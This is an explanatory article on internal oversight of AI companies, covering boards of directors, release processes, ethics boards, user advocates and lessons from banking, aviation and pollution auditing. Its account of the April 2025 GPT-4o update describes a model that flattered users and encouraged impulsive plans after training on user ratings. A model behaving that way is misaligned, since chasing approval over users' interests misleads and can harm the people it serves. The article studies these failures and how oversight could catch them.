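# Internal oversight roles in AI companies: ethics boards, user advocates and product review

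## How AI companies decide what to release, and where oversight roles sit

Internal oversight of AI means that people inside a company, or appointed by it, examine its decisions for harm to users or society. Some sit on ethics boards, some are full-time employees who test a chatbot before launch, and others take part in the review that decides whether a new model is released. Most of them advise someone else who makes the decision. How much these people can achieve depends a good deal on who decides and how early they see the plan.

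### The chain of authority

Under section 141(a) of Delaware's *General Corporation Law*, which governs many large American companies, the board of directors manages the business or directs those who do, unless the law or the company's certificate of incorporation provides otherwise. Every American state has an equivalent rule, according to the corporate law textbook on Open Casebook. Shareholders own the company, elect its directors and must consent to some major transactions, but they have no right to manage the business day to day. According to the State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way*, directors owe duties of loyalty and care to the corporation and its stockholders. They ordinarily owe no such duties to users or the public, though a company can widen its purpose, as Anthropic did by writing a public-benefit aim into its certificate.

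The board appoints the chief executive and can dismiss them. The chief executive delegates to the executives who head research and product, and they delegate further. Schuett (2022), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, outlines this chain of delegation for an AI company. The manager of a single product, or the researcher leading a single project, has the lowest level of responsibility for its risks. Managers of broader areas have the next level, and an executive such as the chief technology officer has ultimate responsibility.

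Directors are far removed from release decisions. The Institute of Internal Auditors' *The Three Lines Model* counts two degrees of separation between a company's owners and its operations, because board members commonly have other jobs and meet only a few times a year. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) counts five major updates to GPT‑4o in ChatGPT in about a year. A board on the usual schedule could hardly have examined each one, so such decisions fall to executives and product managers. An ethicist who reports to one of those managers has to raise objections with the person whose launch those objections would delay.

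### From idea to launch, and after

Companies first decide what a product should do, who it is for, and what will count as success. For a chatbot, training comes next. OpenAI starts from a base model that has already learned from a large body of text, and trains it further on examples of good answers. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses, a scoring system rates them, and training makes highly rated responses more likely. The ratings combine several "reward signals", such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it, and somebody has to decide how much each signal counts.

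Testing follows. In May 2025 OpenAI described four kinds of check on an updated model:

- automated tests of its abilities and behaviour;
- hands-on sessions in which experienced staff talk with it, which the company calls "vibe checks";
- safety tests, some of which can block a launch;
- an A/B test, in which a small share of users get the new version and the company compares their reactions and habits with everyone else's.

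If the results satisfy the people in charge, they launch, watch what happens, and reverse the update if it goes badly.

OpenAI published this account because an update had gone badly. In April 2025 it released a version of GPT‑4o that flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged their impulsive plans. One likely cause was a new reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The model did well in automated tests, and A/B testers liked it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) add in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* that those testers were also more likely to come back daily. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off. OpenAI had no launch test for flattery, so it had to weigh their impression against the favourable results. It chose to release the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

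The episode roughly shows what a change requires at each stage. Before training, the team could have given user ratings less weight by altering a setting. After training, the same correction required more training and another round of tests, and after the A/B test it also meant giving up a version that users had shown they preferred. After launch, the reversal took about a day, but people had already been talking to the model. The reversal also did not fully solve the problem. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the restored version, from March, was also too flattering by the chief executive's account, and that OpenAI did not want to lose its gains in mathematics, science and coding by going back further. A company that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, cannot take them back at all.

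Changes are easiest to make early, during design and the choice of training goals, but oversight tends to come later. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of people who build AI in companies. Teams typically brought users in after settling the core features. The available tools mostly evaluated a model's outputs and gave little help with earlier choices, such as how to frame the problem or which data to use. Some recent studies, however, describe teams that look for bias at the very start. Most of this evidence comes from interviews, so it shows what practitioners report, which may be more or less favorable than what an observer would see.

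### Why the company's interest can part from everyone else's

A company's commercial interests often match the public's. A chatbot that gives wrong answers loses customers, and a company that prevents accidents also avoids lawsuits. The interests diverge when harms don't affect the company's finances. If a criminal uses a model to attack a hospital's computers, the hospital may not be a customer, and its loss won't appear in the product's usage figures.

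Usage figures don't distinguish people who find a chatbot useful from people who cannot stay away from it. By April 2025, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the rate at which people returned to ChatGPT daily or weekly had become an important measure inside OpenAI. A company spokesperson defended it by saying that people come back to a product because it is useful, which is often true.

Competition then influences how quickly companies release products. In October 2025 the head of ChatGPT declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the company faced the greatest competitive pressure it had ever seen. He wrote that the new, safer version was not connecting with users, and a linked memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. In more than 120 of the 161 studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, practitioners or researchers described companies putting other AI development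 ahead of responsible AI work. Leaders often resisted this work when it would cost money or delay a launch.

Suppose a team wants to make its chatbot warmer, with more humour, more interest in the user and more talk of its own "feelings". Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested a similar change in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They altered the internal activity of an open model to raise or lower its friendliness, then randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to versions ranging from cold to very warm. Participants talked with the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

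In the first session, users rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Users never found the warm versions more helpful. Those who used them felt about 6 points sadder when conversations ended and had a stronger wish for AI companionship in future, but their emotional and social health was no better. The researchers estimated that for every 23 people given a warm version instead of a cold one, one additional person came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. Appeal and attachment both peaked at moderate warmth, so a team tuning its product to users' preferences would tend to settle near the setting that produces the most attachment.

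A short A/B test would pick up the 11 points and miss nearly everything else. An engaging feature does not necessarily make users dependent, though. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial with 981 people, in which an expressive voice raised daily use of ChatGPT to 6.2 minutes, from 4.4 with text. People who used it longer were lonelier and more dependent, but among people who spent the same time, voice users were less dependent than text users. The trial did not assign anyone to long sessions, so people prone to dependence may have talked more. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users of companion chatbots over time. More intensive users were more likely to continue, and sustained companionship predicted lower wellbeing, though this is also a correlation. Whoever reviews the warmer chatbot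 has to judge mixed evidence, while the usage figures all favour launch.

### Five kinds of oversight

Companies have given this job to several kinds of people and procedures, whose names and places on the organisation chart vary by company.

| Kind | Task | Usual place in the company |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics board or expert council | Advises on principles, policies and hard cases | Beside senior management or the board of directors, often with outside members |
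| Employed ethicist or responsible AI team | Finds and reduces harms from the company's AI systems | In research, product, policy or legal departments |
| User advocate | Argues for users' interests, including against growth or revenue | In user research, customer support or trust and safety; seldom a separate post |
| Product review | Checks a product or feature for risks before launch and sets conditions | A step in the launch process, with product, legal, privacy and safety staff |
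| Release review | Decides whether a new frontier model may go out, and with what safeguards | Senior executives or a committee close to them |

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. An expert council, unlike an ethics board, consists of outside specialists whose advice does not bind the company. OpenAI has an expert council on wellbeing and AI, whose members include a professor of psychology and a former paediatrician.

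These people and procedures would affect the warmer chatbot at different stages. Early on, a council might discuss what a healthy relationship with a chatbot looks like. A responsible AI team could design a test that runs for a month instead of a few days, and a user advocate could collect accounts from people who struggled to stop using it. Product review could then require a good result on the month-long test before launch. The feature might never go through release review. In the process OpenAI described in 2025, the extra checks for frontier models looked for severe dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and the safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users. After the April episode, the company promised to consider blocking launches over a model's personality too.

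### Models from medicine, privacy law and banking

A research ethics committee reviews proposed studies on human subjects before they begin and can reject them or require changes. Such committees are routine in medicine and the social sciences but rare in computer science. Kirk and colleagues obtained ethics approval and participants' informed consent before giving about two thousand adults a chatbot whose warmth could be adjusted. OpenAI changed the personality of a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users and described no comparable step in its account of the launch process.

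Privacy officers are an example of an oversight role backed by law. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation requires many organisations to appoint a data protection officer, who reports to top management. The employer may not tell the officer how to do the job, or dismiss them for doing it. Such laws seem to influence what engineers worry about. Deng and colleagues found four surveys of how AI practitioners rank ethical concerns. Privacy came first in all four, which the reviewers connect to regulation. The surveys disagreed about where fairness and transparency rank.

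Banks employ compliance and risk staff to check on colleagues who earn the revenue. The "three lines" model, the scheme that writers on AI governance borrow most directly, came from banking. Its exact origins are unclear, but Schuett traces a similar approach to international banking supervisors in 1999 and what was probably the first explicit mention to 2003. The model became popular after the financial crisis of 2007–2008, when regulators began to recommend it.

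### The three lines

The first line is the people who make and sell the product. They are responsible for its risks because they create them and are in the best position to reduce them. The second line is specialists in risk, law or compliance, who advise, monitor and challenge the first. The third line, internal audit, is independent of management and tells the board whether the other two are doing their work. For the warmer chatbot, the product manager would answer for any dependence it caused, a risk specialist would insist on a month-long test, and an auditor would later check whether such tests take place and whether a bad result ever changes a launch.

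The Institute of Internal Auditors revised the model in 2020 and now treats the lines as roles, so one team may hold both first-line and second-line duties. Internal audit cannot take on these duties, because it cannot be independent of management while doing management's work. The Institute also warns that specialists who themselves set policies and limits are part of management.

Under this scheme, Schuett would generally leave the second line to risk and legal departments. Most ethicists, responsible AI teams and user advocates look like second-line staff, but he is wary of classing them that way because in practice such teams rarely consider risk management their responsibility. He argues that an ethics board could do third-line work as long as it is independent of management.

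Critics of the model can point to many problems in banking. First-line staff have often had more to gain from profit than from caution. Second-line specialists can be too close to the people they monitor, may lack the skill to challenge them, and may see only what those people choose to show. Schuett also quotes one study's warning about shared responsibility: "when there are several people in charge—no one really is". He found no high-quality study of whether the model reduces risk. He did find that it was widely adopted, including by 96% of financial institutions in a 2021 survey of audit chiefs in Austria, Germany and Switzerland, but adoption is weak evidence that something works. As of 2022, neither the large technology companies nor the smaller AI laboratories appeared to have adopted the model, though the large companies did have internal auditors.

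Independent experts appointed by the European Commission have since written a close variant of the model into the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can follow voluntarily to comply with the EU's AI Act. According to the Commission, the code's safety chapter concerns only the small number of companies that provide the most advanced models. Measure 8.1 in the Future of Life Institute's copy of the *Safety & Security Chapter* separates four responsibilities: overseeing risk management, owning the risk, supporting and monitoring those who own it, and assuring the board or a similar independent body that the arrangements are adequate. A company can satisfy the measure by, among other things, giving the monitoring to an executive who does not also run research or product development. The measure does not give that executive the power to stop a release.

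## What gives an oversight role influence over a decision

An executive who can monitor a release but cannot stop it still has some influence over it. They can read the test results, comment on them and take an objection to the chief executive. How much influence they have depends partly on what the rules entitle them to do. It also depends on things the rules don't cover, such as whether the launch team tells them everything and whether their manager will hold the objection against them when deciding bonuses.

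### Degrees of formal power

Formal power is what a company's rules, or a contract, entitle a role to do. It comes in degrees, which the warmer chatbot can illustrate:

1. Information: the role learns of a decision, but nobody has to ask what it thinks. An ethicist receives a copy of the launch plan.
2. Consultation: the decision-maker must ask for the role's view first, and may then ignore it. The product manager asks the ethicist about emotional dependence, says thank you and launches.
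3. Advice that needs a written answer: the decision-maker may still refuse, but has to put the reasons on record. The product manager writes that a month-long test would cost too much, and signs the note.
4. Escalation: the role can take the dispute to someone more senior, so the person it disagrees with loses the last word. The ethicist carries the signed refusal to the chief executive, who decides.
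5. Conditions: the role itself sets terms that the team must meet, though a team that meets them may go ahead. The ethicist requires the month-long test, and the team launches once the chatbot has passed it.
6. Veto: the role can stop the launch whatever the team offers, and others cannot simply override it. The ethicist reads the results of the month-long test and the warmer version stays in the laboratory.

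A written answer has some value even when the answer is no. Satterstrom, Vogus and colleagues (2024), in *Voice is not enough*, review research on what happens to ideas that health care staff raise. They point out that someone who receives a reasoned rejection can learn from it, then drop the idea, start on another or keep pushing. In an AI company, the signed note would also let a later auditor see who knew what.

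Conditions, vetoes and escalation overlap in practice. A condition that no team could meet amounts to a veto, and a veto that the chief executive can easily cancel is a form of escalation. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) describes an arrangement between a veto and escalation, in which the company's directors can override the ethics board only with the same voting majority that the ethics board reached.

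The law also limits how firm a veto can be. According to Schuett and colleagues, an external board can bind a company by contract, but the company could still break the contract and would at worst be liable for the breach. They think it is very difficult, and perhaps impossible, for a body inside the company to make legally binding decisions. An internal body's veto therefore lasts only as long as the directors and senior executives choose to honour it. In 2023 the only ethics board they knew of with binding powers was Meta's Oversight Board, which can overrule the company on what stays up on Facebook and Instagram.

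### Independence and access to information

Independence is protection from the people whose decisions the role examines. It has several parts, and a role can easily have some without the others. Appointment is one, because a company that picks every new member of a board can change the board's direction over time. For that reason Schuett and colleagues favour letting a board choose its own later members. They would also forbid dismissal over the substance of a member's decisions. Pay covers raises and bonuses as well as salary. The reporting line determines who writes the reviewer's performance review, and often who hears the bad news first. (European law protects data protection officers on both reporting line and dismissal.)

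If an oversight role has its own budget, the people in it can commission a test that the product team would rather not fund. The right to publish gives even a purely advisory body some leverage, because the company has to consider how the public will react.

An oversight role's influence also depends on access to information, which is often more limited for people who can easily resign. Axon, the company that makes Tasers, had an ethics board of outsiders that held two official meetings a year. In 2022 Axon announced plans for Taser-armed drones in schools without consulting the board first, and nine of the eleven members publicly resigned. Members had little to lose by leaving a board that met so rarely, but they were poorly placed to influence a plan they had not been consulted on.

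The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) delegates some of its work to more than 1,000 Boeing employees, who inspect parts, approve designs and witness tests. These employees see the aircraft up close and have legal authority to decide against their employer's interest. After more than 250 interviews, an expert panel found in the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes* (2024) that managers could still retaliate against them, particularly through salaries and the ranking used to decide furloughs, even though Boeing had already reorganised their unit to reduce interference. Some of these employees had told the panel that managers treated them differently and sometimes reassigned them, according to 6abc's *FAA finds aircraft maker's culture included safety 'gaps,' fear of retaliation*.

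The panel also learned that the managers who set pay and promotions at Boeing might have to investigate safety reports from their own staff. Some employees hesitated to report concerns as a result.

### From noticing a problem to changing the decision

To influence a launch decision, someone has to notice the problem, raise it, be heard before the company commits itself, and then get the decision changed. If any step fails, the launch goes ahead as planned. Power, independence and access matter at different steps.

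An oversight role can fail to correct most serious problems even when each step from noticing a problem to changing the decision succeeds at least half the time. Suppose, hypothetically, that a reviewer notices 80% of the serious problems in new chatbot features and raises 70% of those. Of the problems raised, 60% get a hearing in time, and half of those hearings change the decision. The reviewer then corrects only about 17% of the serious problems (0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5).

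| Invented scenario | Notices | Raises | Gets a hearing in time | Changes the decision | Problems corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 | about 17% |
| Decision-makers give way more often | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.9 | about 30% |
| The reviewer joins earlier | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.5 | about 25% |
| Both changes | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.9 | about 45% |

A perfect veto, which turns every timely objection into a changed decision, would raise the starting figure to only 34%. If every objection were also heard in time, the figure would reach at most 56%, because the reviewer never notices or mentions the rest.

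Noticing depends on access, and on having a test for the right thing, which OpenAI lacked when it released the flattering version of GPT‑4o.

Whether people then raise the problem seems to depend on two fairly separate things. *Distinguishing voice and silence at work* includes a meta-analysis of earlier studies in which speaking up and holding back were almost unrelated (a correlation of −0.15). Speaking up was more closely associated with the belief that it would have an effect, and silence with a lack of psychological safety, the sense that one can take a risk with colleagues without suffering for it. Protection from dismissal might therefore stop a reviewer from withholding bad news, but a reviewer whose objections never change anything will probably still raise fewer of them. The fear of suffering for speaking up has some basis. *Confronting Co-workers* describes how a manager may see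 a critic as a cynic and give them a lower rating, which makes dismissal more likely.

A reviewer who is brought in late has little choice but to approve. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997), an economic theory of who really controls decisions, gives the example of company directors who get involved only when the annual report reaches them. They usually have to rubber-stamp it, as do outside examiners who first see a thesis once it is finished. An ethicist who first sees the warmer chatbot a week before launch is in much the same position.

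After someone raises an objection, decision-makers still have to accept it. According to Satterstrom and colleagues, only a small fraction of staff ideas are ever implemented, and even verifiably good ones meet resistance. They list four common reasons why people in health care turn an idea down at first: the listeners think it is unimportant or unworkable, they do not understand the problems of the colleague who raised it, it would take work away from more powerful staff who regard that work as theirs, or it would give those staff extra work they do not want. A month-long test is this kind of extra work for a product team with a launch date.

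Hospital figures will not apply directly to AI companies. *Investigating voice in action teams* cites a standard definition of employee voice as "informal and discretionary communication", and most of this research concerns people who volunteer a suggestion. Reviewers object as part of their job, which should make it easier for them to raise a problem but may also make their objections easier to discount.

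### Where the chain misleads

In the calculation, each objection gets one chance, but a rejected idea can be raised again. Satterstrom, Kerrissey and DiBenigno (2021), in *The Voice Cultivation Process*, followed one health care team for 31 months and recorded 208 ideas that members raised with people who had more authority. Most were rejected immediately. But the team eventually implemented 49 of the ideas that had seemed to fail, because colleagues remembered and revived them, sometimes after the person who first raised them had left. This took between 41 and 74 weeks. OpenAI updated GPT‑4o often enough that a reviewer who took that long to win an argument would succeed only after several more releases.

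The links also affect one another. In Aghion and Tirole's theory, a subordinate may tell a superior less if the superior can overrule them and the two want sufficiently different things. If they want much the same, the superior's authority can encourage communication. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a veto raises the reviewer's success with timely objections from 0.5 to 0.9, but the product team shares less, so the reviewer now notices only 40% of problems. The result is 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.9, or about 15%, slightly worse than before the veto.

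A veto can also change what people propose. Piezunka, Park and Dahlander (2023) argue that a company which acts on certain suggestions signals its preferences, so contributors send it more of the same. A veto presumably sends a signal too, and a product team that expects one may never suggest a warmer chatbot. This protects users if the feature would have made them dependent, but deprives them of a harmless comfort if it would not. The 17% leaves out any harm prevented this way, and nobody will count the lost benefits either. The team may also describe the change as a small adjustment of tone in the hope of avoiding review.

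An oversight role may make colleagues less careful about risks. Schuett and colleagues warn that other teams might assess risks less thoroughly if they rely on an ethics board, which would be especially bad if the board can do only a quick sanity check. Something similar may have happened in banking. *The Hazards of Expert Control* (Pernell, Jung and Dobbin, 2017) suggests two reasons why banks bought far more new and untested derivatives after many of them had appointed chief risk officers. The managers of trading desks may have policed their own behaviour less once an expert was there to do it, and the risk officers themselves may have favoured the derivatives because they aimed for the best return at a given level of risk.

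Finally, the chain counts only real problems and leaves out false alarms. A reviewer who objected to every feature would therefore score perfectly on noticing and raising problems, at least until people began ignoring the objections.

### When formal power and real influence differ

Aghion and Tirole distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over what happens. In their theory, a boss who knows little about a project will sensibly accept a better-informed subordinate's proposal, for fear of choosing something worse. A safety executive with a veto but no time to read the test results is in the same position. If an executive has held a veto for three years and never used it, teams may be fixing problems beforehand because they know the veto exists, or the executive may be approving whatever arrives. The number of vetoes is consistent with either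 explanation. It would help to know whether teams changed their plans before review, and whether the executive had the staff to examine those plans.

Banks offer some evidence on what a formal oversight post achieves. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required larger American banks to have a risk committee on the board, and the largest to have a chief risk officer too. *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019) compared banks that had to create these positions with banks that already had them, and banks just above the Act's size thresholds with banks just below. Neither the committee nor the officer reduced risk, and there was weak evidence that the officer increased it.

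Ellul and Yerramilli (2010), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, looked at the risk officer's standing instead. For 74 large American bank holding companies, they built an index from measures such as whether the risk officer was among the five best-paid executives, how that pay compared with the chief executive's, and how often the board's risk committee met. When a bank's index rose by one standard deviation, its exposure to losses on the stock market's worst days was 0.62 standard deviations lower the following year. A bank that becomes more cautious might both promote its risk officer and take fewer risks. Ellul and Yerramilli used each bank's history to correct for this, but their result is still weaker evidence of cause than the comparison around the new law. The two findings are compatible, because creating the post may do little if the bank gives its holder no standing.

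An adviser who has the chief executive's trust but no formal power ranks no higher than consultation on the scale above. In Aghion and Tirole's model, though, the adviser's recommendation settles the matter whenever the adviser has learned enough to judge it and the chief executive has not. If the chief executive is well informed with probability *E* and the adviser with probability *e*, this happens with probability (1 − *E*) × *e*. With invented values of 0.2 and 0.9, the adviser effectively decides 72% of the time. Overload and urgency, both common in AI companies, increase that share. This assumes that their goals are similar enough for the chief executive to gain by following the advice.

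Influence of this kind is informal, because it comes from knowledge and relationships. In *Rapid Relationality*, DiBenigno (2020) studied how experts in peripheral, low-power roles build relationships that lead more powerful line managers to cooperate with them. *A Selfless Integrator or a Selfish Quasi-Professional?*, a study of 12 Italian hospitals, finds two routes to lasting influence for staff such as quality managers. Some share what they know and connect different groups, while others keep their knowledge opaque and become niche consultants. The niche route seems a poor fit for oversight, because others can't easily check the overseer's work.

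Informal influence can also disappear without anyone deciding to remove it. Boeing's specialists in human factors, who study how pilots interact with aircraft, were central to designing the flight decks of the 757 and 767. At the time, they worked closely with pilots and engineers in the Seattle area. The FAA panel reports that reorganisation, decentralisation, downsizing and the move of the company's headquarters then gradually reduced their influence. A trusted adviser at an AI company has even less protection, because the chief executive can stop consulting them.

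The last case is a reviewer who has a veto and complete access but lacks independence, because their bonus depends on how many products launch on time. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested the effect of such incentives in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. An audit often cost less than the measurements would have, which suggests that some auditors never took them. Pay can therefore affect whether reviewers look for problems, as well as whether they report them.

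A randomized experiment put half of all 473 eligible plants in two regions under new auditing rules. Each of these plants got a randomly assigned auditor, who received a flat fee from a central pool. Independent inspectors rechecked a fifth of the readings without warning, and in the second year accuracy affected the auditors' pay. Under the old rules, 29% of readings falsely showed a plant within the legal limit. The new rules made such false reports 80% less likely, and the plants cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations. Auditors who worked under both sets of rules at the same time reported more truthfully under the new ones, so the improvement did not come from selecting more honest auditors.

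These auditors also had both independence and access, since they entered the plants and took the readings themselves. The experiment introduced all the changes at once, so its results don't show what a different source of pay would achieve without the rechecks. An AI company could also tie part of its reviewers' bonuses to safety, but the effect depends on how large that part is. At Boeing, product safety accounted for about 4% of the annual incentive award for 2022, so an executive who ignored it would have lost very little.

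## Ethics boards and expert councils

Outside members of an AI company's ethics board, such as professors, are harder to punish than employees because they have no launch bonus to lose and no manager in the product team. But they depend on the company to tell them what it is planning, so they are also easier to leave out.

Schuett and colleagues define an ethics board as a collective body intended to promote an organisation's ethical behaviour. Its members can be employees, outsiders or both. Unlike a board of directors, which gets its authority from company law, an ethics board has only the powers that the company grants it, usually the power to advise. An expert council consists of outside specialists who only advise, often on a single subject such as mental health. Some bodies fit both descriptions, including Axon's ethics board and Google's short-lived advisory council, which consisted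 of outsiders who could only advise.

### Five design choices

Anyone setting up an ethics board has to decide on its responsibilities, legal structure, membership, decision-making process and resources. Schuett and colleagues review the options for each and consider how they would affect risk. Their conclusions are informed judgements based on existing boards and corporate governance in general, because nobody has run an experiment on ethics boards like the one on Gujarat's auditors.

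They suggest six possible responsibilities, and a board can have several at once.

| Responsibility | What the board might do | When it would help most |
|---|---|---|
| Advising the directors | Argue against a risky research priority, partnership or funding round | The directors understand risk and are willing to act on it |
| Overseeing releases and publications | Write a release strategy, or examine one model or paper | Members have the expertise and time, and the company has to follow their decisions |
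| Supporting risk assessments | Point out missing hazards, try to get round a safety filter, commission outside testers | Other teams keep doing their own assessments properly |
| Reviewing risk management | Check whether procedures that look good on paper work in practice | The company has no internal audit function |
| Interpreting ethics principles | Decide whether a project breaks a published principle | The principles are public and carry weight inside the company |
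| Hearing whistleblowers | Take a concern to the directors, or advise the employee on legal help | Employees know about this role and trust the board |

A company can change how it releases a model without stopping the launch. In a staged release, which OpenAI used for its early language model GPT‑2, the company releases a small version first and a larger one only if it sees no meaningful misuse. A company can also keep the model on its own servers and give customers access through an interface, so that it can screen them and cut some off.

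Handling whistleblower reports is the most delicate role. Suppose an engineer finds a severe safety flaw, but the research lead wants to release the model anyway and threatens to fire the engineer for speaking up. An ethics board could take the matter to the directors. The engineer could also share sensitive details with less worry about confidentiality than with a journalist, because the board belongs to the company or has a contract with it. Schuett and colleagues find the idea very promising but warn that it could easily make things worse.

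On legal structure, the main choice is between an internal board and an external one. Employees on an internal board know whom to ask and how the company really works, but management can dismiss them or close the board whenever it likes. An external board is a separate legal entity with a contract. It is more independent, it makes a more credible promise to the public, and it could serve several companies and build up expertise that way. It also learns things more slowly, and few companies want to tie their hands like this. Meta did so for its Oversight Board by putting two entities in between. Meta funds a trust and appoints the trustees, the trust funds and manages a company, and that company contracts with the board's members. (Anthropic also uses a trust, though for choosing some of its directors.)

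Existing boards have between 5 and 22 members. A large board can take more cases and include more kinds of people, but it has more trouble reaching agreement. On a small board, a single conflict of interest matters more. Executives listen more to senior members, which is important when a board can only advise, but senior people are hard to recruit. Celebrities can be useful for the company's publicity, and very controversial members can drive other candidates away. The first appointments matter most, so Schuett and colleagues would often have them made by a special committee with enough time and knowledge to choose well. Meta used such a committee, while Axon's directors appointed the first members.

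Voting rules can decide cases. Schuett and colleagues warn that a high voting threshold can bias a board toward inaction. The effect of inaction on users depends on the default. On an eleven-member board that needs a two-thirds majority, or eight votes, four members can block a decision. They can let a launch through if it goes ahead unless the board objects, or hold it up if it needs the board's approval. A board that can meet only when the company convenes it may not get to vote in an emergency.

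A board that the company funds year by year has to worry about next year's budget. Meta reduced this problem by funding the Oversight Board's trust several years ahead. Information is harder to secure than money. A company can withhold facts, delay them or bury them in long documents. Its managers' reports will tend to be too positive, while whistleblowers' reports may be too negative. Schuett and colleagues recommend combining several sources and checking the important facts against each other, which takes time that part-time members may not have. A board can also hire its own law firm or testers, but if the company has already commissioned the same examination, the board pays a lot to confirm its findings.

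These choices depend on one another. A board meant to examine every release needs members who are available every few weeks, and those members will expect a salary. Oversight Board members reportedly earn six figures. Axon paid each member $5,000 a year plus $5,000 for each meeting attended, or $15,000 for a year with two meetings, and covered travel. That is reasonable pay for occasional policy advice, but it covers little product review.

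### Google's council and Axon's board

In 2019 Google announced an Advanced Technology External Advisory Council of outside members. The choice of Kay Coles James, the president of a right-wing think tank, and Dyan Gibbens, the chief executive of a drone company, immediately caused controversy, and employees petitioned to have them removed. Another member, Alessandro Acquisti, announced on Twitter that he was resigning in protest at how Google had set up the council. Google closed the council about a week after announcing it.

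The council never advised on anything, so its failure is little evidence of whether Google would have listened. It does show that employees, as well as executives, can reject a board. Google might have learned of the objections by asking its staff before publishing the names. But a company that drops every candidate whom some employees dislike may end up with a council that agrees with those employees about most things.

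Axon's board lasted three years, and an outside organisation, the Policing Project, supported it with staff, research and drafting. The board ended in June 2022 with the mass resignation over the Taser drones, and Axon paused the drone project that month. Late in 2022, Axon announced a new Ethics & Equity Advisory Council. Its role seems narrower because, according to Schuett and colleagues, it comments on only some of Axon's products, with racial equity and ethics in mind.

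### Standing committees at Microsoft and IBM

Some companies rely on internal committees that have lasted longer and attracted less attention. Microsoft's Aether (AI, Ethics and Effects in Engineering and Research) committee advises the company's leadership. Its working groups have covered fairness, making AI systems understandable, how people work with AI, reliability and safety, and engineering practice. The committee regularly invites engineers to join its discussions, and it is separate from Microsoft's case-by-case review of sensitive uses. IBM also has an internal AI ethics board.

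It is hard to say what these committees have changed. In 2018 Eric Horvitz, a senior Microsoft researcher who helped lead Aether, said publicly that the company had given up significant sales because of the committee's recommendations. If so, those lost sales are better evidence of Aether's influence than a list of principles would be. But outsiders can't judge the claim without knowing which sales these were and whether Microsoft would have made them without the committee. Schuett and colleagues credit another internal body, DeepMind's Institutional Review Committee, with a key role in the release of AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins. Here too, it is unclear what the company would have done without the committee.

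An internal committee that works well may leave almost no public trace, because outsiders don't hear about the bad ideas it persuades product teams to drop. Google's and Axon's boards are famous because they broke down in public. The well-known cases therefore probably make ethics boards look worse than they are, though companies' own accounts are probably too favorable.

### OpenAI's Expert Council on Well-Being and AI

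Unusually, both the advice from OpenAI's council and the company's response became public. In 2025, while designing parental controls for ChatGPT, the company began informally consulting experts on young people, mental health and technology. That September, it wrote in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) that the council would advise on product, research and policy decisions, but that OpenAI "remains accountable for the choices we make".

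That phrase means OpenAI can't blame the experts when something goes wrong, but also that the experts can't stop anything. When OpenAI formally introduced the council on 14 October 2025, it promised regular check-ins and recurring meetings, but it did not promise to consult the council before any particular launch or to answer its advice in writing. The council's formal power was at most consultation, and only when OpenAI chose to consult it.

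OpenAI's well-being council started with eight members, from institutions that included Harvard, Stanford and Oxford, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *OpenAI forms AI, well-being council*. None was an expert in suicide prevention, as Belanger (2025) noted in *OpenAI unveils "wellness" council; suicide prevention expert not included*, although a lawsuit had already accused ChatGPT of acting as a teenager's "suicide coach". By June 2026, OpenAI's own list had only six members, none from Stanford or Oxford, and the company did not explain the change there.

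One member, the former paediatrician Robert Ross, had already served on a commission that advised OpenAI's nonprofit parent. When OpenAI announced that commission in April 2025, it needed the California attorney general's approval for a plan to free its business from the nonprofit's control. Fortune (2025) suggested that such prominent advisers could help the company's credibility at a convenient time. That is a fair suspicion about OpenAI's motives, but it doesn't show whether Ross or anyone else gave lenient advice, and the council's later behaviour suggests they didn't.

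The council's clearest known influence is on parental controls. Individual members helped OpenAI decide which controls to build first and how to notify parents when a teenager seemed to be in acute distress, and their comments changed the tone of those messages. This is OpenAI's own account, but it is modest and believable. OpenAI had already decided to build the controls and wanted help building them well.

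### The "adult mode" dispute

The council's next known advice went against what OpenAI wanted on sexual content, a subject that had interested the company for some time. In May 2024 OpenAI wrote in a policy document that it was exploring whether it could responsibly offer such material "in age-appropriate contexts" (Michigan Public, 2024). Joanne Jang, who helped write the document, said the aim was to give people as much control as possible without breaking the law or violating other people's rights, but she ruled out deepfakes.

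On 14 October 2025, hours after OpenAI introduced the council, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced on X that ChatGPT would offer erotica to adults from December. According to a Wall Street Journal report retold in The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, he had not warned employees, and the timing frustrated some of them. Council members had met OpenAI's teams in person the week before. The plan isn't in OpenAI's description of that meeting, and it isn't clear whether anyone there told the members about it.

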